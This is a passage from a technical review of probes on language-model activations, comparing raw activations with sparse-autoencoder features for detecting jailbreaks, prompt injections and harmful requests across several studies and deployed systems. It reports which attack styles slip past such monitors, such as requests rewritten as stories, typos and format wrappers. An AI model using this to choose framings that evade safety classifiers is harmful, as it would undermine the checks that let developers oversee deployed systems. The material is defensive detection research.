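Fomin compared raw activations with SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B, using a public SAE with 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on an average token. The SAE takes activations from layer 27, the deepest layer with a trained SAE available. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the pooled AUROC was 0.912 for raw activations and 0.838 for SAE features. Accuracy, weighted by the number of prompts in each dataset, was 81.8 and 74.5 percent, respectively.

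The table gives accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was left out of training. Accuracy is the share of attacks caught for a fully malicious dataset and the share of prompts let through for a fully benign one.

| Held-out dataset | Prompts | Malicious (%) | Raw, layer 31 | Raw, layer 27 | SAE, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 15,000 | 95 | 63.1 | 59.9 | 26.1 |
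| LLMail (injections in emails) | 9,998 | 100 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 58.4 |
| InjecAgent (injections in tool output) | 1,054 | 100 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 10,114 | 100 | 79.4 | 73.4 | 65.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 1,034 | 100 | 55.8 | 61.4 | 41.9 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 100 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 100 | 42.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |
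| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 10,000 | 50 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 5,000 | 40 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 8,236 | 30 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Deepset (mixed) | 546 | 37 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 0 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Enron emails | 10,000 | 0 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 0 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
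| SoftAge | 1,001 | 0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Weighted average | 105,034 | 47 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 74.5 |

The difference in layers does not explain the SAE's lower average, since a raw probe at layer 27 did slightly better than the one at layer 31. But the average depends heavily on one dataset. BIPIA alone supplies

15,000 × (63.1 − 26.1) / 105,034 ≈ 5.3

of the 7.3 points between the layer-31 probe and the SAE probe. LLMail and Mosscap supply another 2.6 between them. Over the remaining 14 datasets, the SAE probe is ahead by about 0.8 points, and it beats the layer-31 probe on 9 of the 17.

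None of the three datasets that determine the average is a jailbreak collection. BIPIA is also an unstable test for the raw probe, whose accuracy on it was 63.1 percent at layer 31, 14.2 percent at layer 25 and 7.4 percent at layer 19. Part of the problem is that Fomin flagged a prompt when its score passed 0.5, but the best threshold for BIPIA was 0.01.

The two dedicated jailbreak datasets give opposite results. On WildJailbreak, the SAE probe leads by 2.1 points, or about 46 prompts. Both probes are less accurate there than a classifier that labels every prompt malicious, which would score 90.5 percent. The accuracies don't show whether the SAE probe caught more attacks or raised fewer false alarms. Moving the raw probe four tokens later, to the end of the whole input, raised its accuracy from 78.6 to 85.7 percent, a gain more than three times the SAE probe's lead.

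On the multilingual jailbreaks, the raw probe leads by 13.9 points, or by 19.5 if both probes use layer 27. This gap is the clearest jailbreak result in Fomin's Llama comparison, and it fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes transfer worse to other languages on average. However, the dataset contains only about a thousand prompts and no benign ones.

### How well the comparison tests SAE features

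Fomin's SAE probe used an L2 penalty, so it could put weight on all 131,072 features, more than the number of training prompts. The probe that Smith and colleagues expected to generalise was k-sparse, meaning it used only k features. Fomin's comparison therefore can't show whether a small set of sensible features would have transferred better.

The strength of the penalty is also unclear. Fomin used scikit-learn, where a smaller value of the parameter C means a stronger penalty. The methods section gives C = 1.0, but a footnote gives C = 0.1 for the main comparison. A value that works well for the 4,096 entries of the residual stream may not work well for a dictionary 32 times as large.

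The SAE probe's performance also depended on which token it read. On the datasets with both kinds of prompt, its mean AUROC was 0.867 at the end of the user's message and 0.904 at the end of the whole input. Fomin used the earlier token for the main comparison, partly because it led to fewer shortcut features. He says the choice affected raw activations less. Neither probe used max pooling, which had helped SAE probes in several of the 2024 and 2025 comparisons.

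LODO trains a separate classifier for each held-out dataset, and Fomin combined the scores from all 17 to calculate one AUROC. Suppose one classifier gives a held-out benign dataset scores around 0.3, and another gives a held-out malicious dataset scores around 0.2. Those prompts count as ranked in the wrong order, even though no single classifier compared them. The pooled AUROC therefore falls if a method's scores shift from one classifier to the next.

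A small neural network trained on the raw activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, close to the SAE probe's 0.838. The network had the same input as the linear probe, so missing information cannot explain why it scored lower than that probe. The SAE probe's low score is therefore only weak evidence that the SAE discarded useful information, and overfitting or inconsistent score scales could explain part of it. The confidence intervals, 0.911 to 0.915 for raw activations and 0.836 to 0.841 for SAE features, cover only chance variation in the prompts. A different choice of 17 datasets could change the difference between the two probes by much more.

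### The reversal on Gemma

On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe had a weighted accuracy of 76.2 percent under LODO, compared with 68.3 percent for the raw probe. Fomin used a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 42, the layer he also lists for the raw probe. He concludes that the advantage of raw activations is specific to Llama.

The SAE probe's lead on Gemma may come from a threshold that happened to suit it better. The raw probe's pooled AUROC is higher on Gemma (0.920) than on Llama (0.912), but its accuracy is 13.5 points lower. Since it ranks prompts well but misclassifies almost a third of them, its threshold is probably badly placed. Fomin reports no AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma, so the two probes can't be compared there without the effect of the threshold. The SAE's lead could also be real, since Gemma Scope 2 is a newer collection and a better SAE might lose less.

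A partial test on Llama 3.3 70B compared both kinds of probe at layer 50. Raw activations reached 83.0 percent and SAE features 81.2 percent. Individual datasets differed far more than the averages:

| Held-out dataset | Raw, layer 50 | SAE, layer 50 |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Multilingual jailbreaks | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| InjecAgent | 28.7 | 100.0 |
| BIPIA | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| Enron emails | 80.5 | 92.7 |

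On WildJailbreak, the SAE probe led by 2.1 points on the 8B model but trailed by 8.9 points on the 70B model. On multilingual jailbreaks, it clearly lost on the 8B model but tied on the 70B model. These changes between two models from the same family suggest that the kind of probe does not by itself determine transfer to a given jailbreak dataset. A developer choosing a probe would have to run the test on the model they use.

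### Coefficient retention

SAE features gave Fomin a way to see which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets. A feature that detects attacks in general should keep about the same weight whichever dataset is missing from training. He defines the coefficient retention of feature j as

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. He calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

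With invented weights for two features and three datasets, the calculation looks like this:

| Missing from training | Weight of feature A | Ratio | Weight of feature B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | – | 1.50 | – |
| First dataset | 1.90 | 0.95 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| Second dataset | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Third dataset | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Feature A has a retention of 0.03, because nearly all its weight came from the third dataset. Feature B has a retention of 0.80 and counts as stable. One of Fomin's real features is like feature A: it kept only 3 percent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

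Among the 50 SAE features with the largest weights, 14 (28 percent) were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 (44 percent) on Gemma 3 27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14 percent at 0.3 and 56 percent at 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a developer who compared only those rates would have kept them. Retention can catch such a feature because it tests whether the pattern holds when a dataset is removed. To explain a prompt's score, Fomin also multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention. This changed the list of the 20 most important features for 98 percent of the prompts he checked, but nobody has tested whether people find the new lists more useful.

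A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. InjecAgent is the only dataset with instructions planted in tool output. A feature that correctly detects such instructions could lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is held out, because the classifier no longer has examples of that attack. The minimum in the formula makes this more likely, since a large drop with one dataset held out is enough to give a feature low retention.

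Removing all 14 shortcut features also barely changed the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets (from 0.867 to 0.866), presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

### How easily a classifier can identify the dataset

Fomin trained another linear classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. At layer 27, its accuracy was 96.6 percent with SAE features and 86.4 percent with raw activations. Raw activations from layer 31 gave 89.1 percent. Guessing among 18 equally likely datasets would give 5.6 percent.

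The SAE made information about the source more usable, in Xu and colleagues' sense, for a linear classifier. This fits Smith and colleagues' suggestion that an SAE may represent shortcuts as cleanly as the signal. On Gemma, however, the SAE probe had the higher LODO accuracy even though a larger share of the top SAE features were shortcuts.

Changing a prompt's format may be enough to disrupt an SAE probe. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran 1,000 prompts through 27 SAEs from eight language models. They compared small edits to punctuation or wording with larger changes around the request, such as an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. In all 27 SAEs, the changes around the request produced stronger recurring shifts in feature activations than the small edits did.

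They then trained linear safety classifiers on SAE features from unaltered prompts and tested them on altered ones. For a linear classifier, the change in score splits exactly into one term per feature:

change in score = Σⱼ wⱼ · (fⱼ(altered prompt) − fⱼ(original prompt)).

A feature contributes only if its activation shifts, however large its weight, and a strong shift can make even a feature with a modest weight contribute a lot. Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features whose activations shifted most and in a consistent direction. On new versions of the format alterations, these features accounted for 43 percent of the total contributions on Gemma 3 4B and 56 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, ignoring whether each contribution raised or lowered the score.

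Raw activations respond to surface changes too. David and colleagues found that a single typo rotates the residual stream at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer. The effect falls below 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. A linear probe that read one token caught 97.4 percent of malicious prompts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but 85.4 percent when each message had several typos, many near the end. The two studies use different measures, so they don't show which kind of probe is more sensitive. A fair test would apply the same wrappers and typos to both.

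### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources. The table gives the change in accuracy under LODO.

| Method | What it changes | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the classifier so that a second one cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
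| Weighting by inverse size | Gives prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | Gives each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing classes | Equalises malicious and benign weight, within each dataset or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing SAE shortcuts (Gemma only) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

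Small averages hide large changes on individual datasets. Subspace projection replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are 16 perpendicular directions of length one. This removes everything in h that lies along those directions. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect on the average. The directions that identify a dataset must therefore also help detect some attacks, so a developer cannot simply delete them. Adversarial training had a similar problem, with a gain of about 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap.

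Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap on Llama, but that gap is in AUROC and the changes are in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. A method could rank prompts better without improving accuracy at that threshold. The best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so accuracy at 0.5 depends partly on how close 0.5 happens to be to each dataset's best threshold.

All these methods reweight existing prompts or change the classifier's inputs. None adds or rewrites a prompt, so the results are not evidence against the kind of data curation Smith and colleagues did by hand. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports a more encouraging result from adding training data. A standard probe scored a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test but only 0.87 when it had to distinguish each attack from a clean copy of the same conversation. Adding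 clean copies to the training data raised the second score to 0.98.

That gain was measured on applications that also appeared in the training data, such as banking or travel. Held-out jailbreak datasets would be a harder test. Adding matched harmless prompts to each malicious dataset would remove the problem of one-class datasets. A developer could then repeat LODO with both raw activations and SAE features.

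### SAEGuardBench

SAE features show larger losses in a second 2026 benchmark, SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Rahman introduces it in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author preprint.

| Model | Raw AUROC | SAE AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
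| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman reports that the difference persists across layers, with wider SAEs, with non-linear classifiers and in transfer tests. A linear probe on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. The project page gives no SAE score for the same test, so it doesn't show the size of the difference in transfer, which is the most relevant number for unseen jailbreak styles. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

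The SAE score for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.477, is below chance and looks wrong. Fomin's SAE probe on the same model had a pooled AUROC of 0.838, with each test dataset held out of training. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses SAE features to detect harmful prompts without harm labels. Its AUROC on Llama 3 8B stayed between 0.858 and 0.936 as the SAE's training penalty varied by a factor of 1,000. The test prompts and SAEs differ between these studies, but a probe trained with labels should not do so much worse than an unsupervised detector.

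An AUROC below 0.5 can be genuine if a shortcut learned in training predicts the opposite label in new data, but it can also come from a mistake in the set-up. An SAE trained on another version of the model, or given activations on the wrong scale, would produce poor features without affecting the raw probe. To rule that out, Rahman would need to report how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations in this experiment. With this model excluded, SAE features still do worse than raw activations in every comparison, by 0.05 to 0.24.

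Rahman's explanation is that SAEs are trained to minimize reconstruction error, which weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In a hypothetical case, activations have a variance of 99 along a direction that reflects topic and 1 along another that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. An SAE that keeps only the first direction loses 1 percent of the variance but all the information a probe needs to detect harm.

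As evidence, Rahman found that, among the directions related to safety, the second principal component carries 13 percent of the variance in the SAE reconstruction but 58 percent in the residual, the part the SAE left out. A principal component is a direction chosen because the data vary a lot along it. However, these percentages are shares of different totals. If the reconstruction held 80 percent of the overall variance and the residual 20 percent, the component would account for 10.4 percent of the overall variance through the reconstruction and 11.6 percent through the residual. The SAE would then have kept about half of the component's variance, and a probe with a larger weight on that direction might recover much of the signal.

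The explanation also predicts losses on familiar data, because the discarded direction is missing there too. But in the DeepMind experiment, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction lost almost no performance on prompts from the training sources. Both findings can be right, since the probe may have classified those prompts using shortcuts that the SAE kept. A test on familiar prompts, carefully matched so that shortcuts don't work, would separate the explanations.

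Rahman also trained a classifier on raw activations and SAE features together. It reached between 88 and 106 percent of the raw probe's performance, depending on the model. Adding SAE features therefore helped little on the best model and made detection worse on at least one other, probably because the extra inputs made overfitting easier.

Rahman's proposed system, InterpGuard, uses only raw activations to decide whether to flag a prompt. It then runs the SAE on flagged prompts and lists the most active features with their descriptions, to give a reviewer some idea of what the prompt contains. For 98 percent of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features described a safety concept. To judge whether the list helps a reviewer recognise false alarms, Rahman would also need the percentage for harmless prompts that the probe flagged.

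## Deployed probes and SAE-based defences, 2025 to 2026

Google and Anthropic both built probes on raw activations to protect their own products. Neither company's paper compares raw activations with SAE features, so the papers don't test which transfers better. But both companies tested their probes on attacks absent from training, using far more test data than Smith and colleagues had. The strongest results for SAE features come from a detector of personal data and from a defence that changes a model's activations instead of scoring them.

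### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mention SAE probes as related work but did not test any. Several of the researchers had worked on the March 2025 jailbreak experiment, after which their team deprioritised SAE research.

Their training set is small, with 1,928 short cyberattack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled the attacks and the hard negatives, such as requests to check code for vulnerabilities. The ordinary prompts used for training came from one Google product, and those used for testing came from another. The researchers also built test prompts of up to a million tokens by hiding short requests in large amounts of code. They then discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the short request inside also appeared in the training data.

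They kept jailbreaks out of the training data and tested on two kinds. For the first, they applied published jailbreaks, including optimised suffixes, to cyberattack prompts. For the second, a language model rewrote each request as part of a story, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful.

The probes differ mainly in how they pool across tokens. The basic linear probe averages its token scores. A variant uses the same training but keeps a moving average when it scores a new prompt,

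mⱼ = ½ sⱼ + ½ mⱼ₋₁,

where sⱼ is the score of token j, and takes the highest value of m. The attention probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

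The table gives error rates in percent at the chosen threshold. The last column is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the request.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
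| Short hard negatives | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
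| Published jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe missed 70.5 percent of the published jailbreaks with mean pooling but only 3.0 percent with a moving average, at almost the same false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts. Mean pooling probably did worse because a jailbreak surrounds the request with many low-scoring tokens, which pull down the mean. However, the moving-average probe flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 13.6 percent of ordinary long prompts.

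The linear results may also understate how well linear probes can perform. On datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Kramár and colleagues' best designs beat the logistic regression by about 3 points on average, so an SAE probe that matched logistic regression would still fall short of the best raw-activation probes.

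The selected probe missed 2.4 percent of the published jailbreaks but 42.5 percent of the requests rewritten as stories, though it was trained on neither. A jailbreak such as an added suffix leaves the original request in place, while a story can replace its wording completely. The gap fits the evidence that probes rely heavily on wording. The prompted model also did worse on stories than on published jailbreaks, but it missed only half as many stories as the probe. The test sets contain no harmless requests inside jailbreaks, a control that the DeepMind experiment seems to have lacked too.

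The researchers conclude that a probe needs both a good design and varied training data to generalise broadly. They tested extra training data for only one kind of shift, long prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9 to 1.3 percent, but training took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe missed 3.0 percent without training on any long prompts, because it takes the highest local average instead of averaging over the whole prompt. They report no matching experiment for jailbreaks or multi-turn attacks, so it is unclear how many of the missed stories the probe would have caught with a few hundred more training examples.

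In the best combination, the probe decides the clear cases and passes about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since added to Gemini.

### Anthropic's probes for whole exchanges

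*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's linear probe, which uses the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. The probe screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores both the prompt and the model's reply token by token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

The training examples are synthetic and follow the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a constitution, a list of the kinds of content to allow or forbid, and generate examples from it. They then augment these examples and add large pools of benign text. If the rules change, developers can edit the constitution and generate new data. For the probe, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4,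 but found that the original labels worked about as well. They trained on roughly a quarter of the available examples because more did not help.

The labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem for a probe that scores every token. A harmful exchange may open with harmless text that also occurs in harmless exchanges. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout that opening. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, giving z̄ₜ at token t, and then minimise

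loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no label y, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on high scores. In an invented example, if the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3, the last point gets 99.8 percent of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 2.7 for a plain average, which would penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.0 instead of 1.0, so the weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

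Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by people paid to attack the system, none of whose exchanges had been used to train any classifier. They set the threshold to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4 percent of the attacks produced a harmful answer without triggering the probe. The probe did better than a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier and almost as well as one about three times that model's size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Removing the averaging, removing the weighted loss, or using fewer layers each raised the success rate of attacks.

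The 1.4 percent is not directly comparable with Google's miss rates. An attack also counts as unsuccessful if the model refuses or gives a useless answer, so the figure depends partly on Claude's own safety training. Holding out attackers also differs from holding out styles, since two attackers may well use the same kind of role play. And unlike Smith and colleagues' probes, which had only the prompt, this probe scores the reply, so it can catch an attack in an unfamiliar style once the model starts to write harmful text.

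Most studies that compared linear probes with SAEs used a single layer, so their results don't reflect the benefit of using all layers. An SAE probe could combine layers too, but it would need a trained SAE for each one, and running those SAEs would take far more compute than the linear probe's one multiplication per activation entry.

Anthropic uses a probe of this kind to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model. The system then averages the two scores. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The probe's errors were less similar to the language model's than two language models' errors were to each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

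### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that SAE features did outperform linear probes at detecting names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire trained the detector with Rakuten and sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

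Goodfire could not train on customers' real data for privacy reasons, so the training set was entirely synthetic. The real messages used for testing therefore differed greatly from the training data in format, length and the mix of personal data, and Goodfire could not look at them in advance. The detector runs a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the messages and classifies every token. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12 of that model, using English and Japanese web text.

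The comparison included several alternatives:

- an SAE probe, whose classifier was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote)
- raw-activation probes using a random forest or XGBoost, another method based on decision trees
- attention probes on raw activations and on SAE features
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task

Goodfire judged the methods mainly by recall, the share of personal data they found. On the real messages, the SAE probe had higher recall than every other probe, and its recall fell less between synthetic and real data. Recall fell most for the raw-activation probes with decision trees, while the attention probes came closer to the SAE probe. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough.

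The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find personal data. Large commercial models prompted for the same task performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much. These figures support using a probe, but a raw-activation probe would have a similar cost advantage.

The experiment doesn't show that SAE features transfer better than a linear probe on raw activations, because neither of the main probes was linear. Decision trees test one value at a time, which favours SAE features over single entries of the residual stream, as Bricken and colleagues had found. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and chose the best-performing classifier for each type of input. If it made that choice on synthetic data, a linear probe might still have transferred better to the real messages.

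The attention probe on raw activations is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse, so decision trees may not explain the whole result. Goodfire was surprised and suggests several reasons. The shift to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. The SAE had 8 features per activation dimension instead of the more usual 32, which may keep it from splitting one concept across many features. The detector also classified tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

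Language seems to have mattered. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in the Japanese and mixed settings, but not in the English-only one. These results are consistent with the poor transfer between languages that Kantamneni and colleagues found, because Rakuten's detector was trained on both languages and did not have to transfer from one to the other.

Personal data may also be easier for an SAE to detect than harmful intent. A phone number looks much the same from one message to the next, and nobody is trying to disguise it. Bricken and colleagues also trained on synthetic prompts, but on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than SAE features on their human-written test set. The Rakuten result is good evidence that SAE features can transfer from synthetic to real text, but we can infer little from it about requests that someone has deliberately rewritten.

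### How CC-Delta selects features

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used SAE features to counter jailbreaks without classifying prompts as harmful or harmless. Their method, CC-Delta, identifies features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then changes them back while the model writes its answer.

The researchers combined 808 harmful requests with twelve jailbreaks. Six were wrappers, which leave the request intact and put text such as a persona around it. The other six rewrote the request, for example by splitting up its sensitive words or adding appeals to authority. CC-Delta selected its features using five of the wrappers and half of the requests. The remaining wrapper and all six rewriting methods were the held-out styles.

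For each pair of prompts, the method compares only the tokens of the request itself, which are the same in both. If the request has T tokens, the difference for feature i is

dᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(hₜ) − (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(h̃ₜ),

where hₜ is the activation at token t in the plain request and h̃ₜ the activation at the same token inside the jailbreak. The selection then has three steps:

1. Discard features that change in more than 95 percent of the pairs, since they probably reflect formatting.
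2. Test whether each remaining feature tends to change in the same direction. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test does this by ranking the differences by size and comparing the positive ranks with the negative ones. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent.
3. Rank the features that pass by the size of their median change divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.

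The comparison works only when the jailbreak puts text before the request. In these models, a token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, so a suffix would leave the request's activations unchanged and every difference would be zero.

To steer the model, CC-Delta adds each selected feature's average difference, Δᵢ, back to that feature and keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is equivalent to

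h′ = h + α Σᵢ Δᵢ dirᵢ,

where the sum covers the selected features, dirᵢ is the residual-stream direction of feature i, and α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every token, so a developer can calculate it once and run the model without the SAE. The SAE's whole contribution is to help choose one direction.

### Results on four models

Assogba and colleagues compared CC-Delta with a dense version of steering, which adds the mean difference between the raw activations of plain and jailbroken requests. They measured safety on a scale where 100 means no answer was harmful, and checked how much each defence damaged the model's fluency, knowledge and ability to follow instructions. The table gives the highest safety score each kind of steering reached without losing more than 10 points on any of these three measures.

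The second group of rows uses PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the request based on the target's answers. The last column is OpenAI's moderation service, used to block harmful prompts.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twelve jailbreaks* | | | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
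| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 78.9 |
| *PAIR* | | | | |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 39.4 |

Across the twelve jailbreaks, CC-Delta beat dense steering on all four models, though by less than half a point on Gemma 2 9B. On the held-out styles alone, it had a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on every model, while dense steering was ahead on the familiar styles on Gemma 2 9B. Researchers had hoped that sparse features would help more on unfamiliar styles than on familiar ones, but the earlier DeepMind results with probes had shown the opposite.

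CC-Delta also had an extra setting to adjust, the number of features, which gave it more chances to find a good combination of settings within the 10-point limit. Steering of either kind was a weak defence at that limit. The moderation filter scored higher on safety in every row, though Assogba and colleagues did not count the harmless prompts it might block. On Llama, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly gave a safety score of 77.3 on the twelve jailbreaks, above CC-Delta's 74.1, with almost no loss of usefulness. CC-Delta can score much higher if the developer accepts more damage. With a 25-point limit, it reached 66.7 against PAIR on Llama, while dense steering stayed at 18.3.

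Earlier studies had found steering with SAE features ineffective. Assogba and colleagues point out that those studies changed only a few features, while CC-Delta often needed to change tens or hundreds.

The selected features are hard to interpret. On Llama, the top 25 all became weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 were never active there. The highest-ranked feature responds to text about freedom of speech, but others have descriptions such as music artists or healthy drinks. Someone choosing features by their descriptions, as Marks had proposed, would have rejected most of them.

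Eleven of the top twelve features also had nearly the same average strength on plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.2, despite their unrelated descriptions. These similar strengths may therefore have a shared cause that has little to do with harm. It could be position, since a plain request starts near the beginning of the prompt and a wrapped one comes later. Putting harmless text as long as the wrapper before the plain request would test this.

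### Steering, detection and paired prompts

A direction that works better for steering won't necessarily work better as a detector. Steering succeeds if adding a vector makes the model's answers safer without lowering their quality, whereas a detector has to score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Both prompts in every CC-Delta training pair contain a harmful request, so the method never had to learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

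The steering step also adds no information that a linear probe could use. CC-Delta adds the same vector v to each activation, so a probe with weights w at that layer would compute

w·(h + v) + b = w·h + b + w·v.

Every score moves by the same amount, w·v, so the ranking of prompts and the AUROC stay the same.

The features might still be useful in a detector, but the Llama results give reason for doubt. A feature that is active on a plain harmful request but inactive inside a jailbreak would miss the jailbreak. If it is also inactive on harmless prompts, its inactivity cannot indicate a jailbreak either. Yeo and colleagues' refusal features had a similar weakness, since they grouped successful jailbreaks with harmless prompts. The same inactivity can make such a feature a good target for steering, because restoring the feature may restore the refusal.

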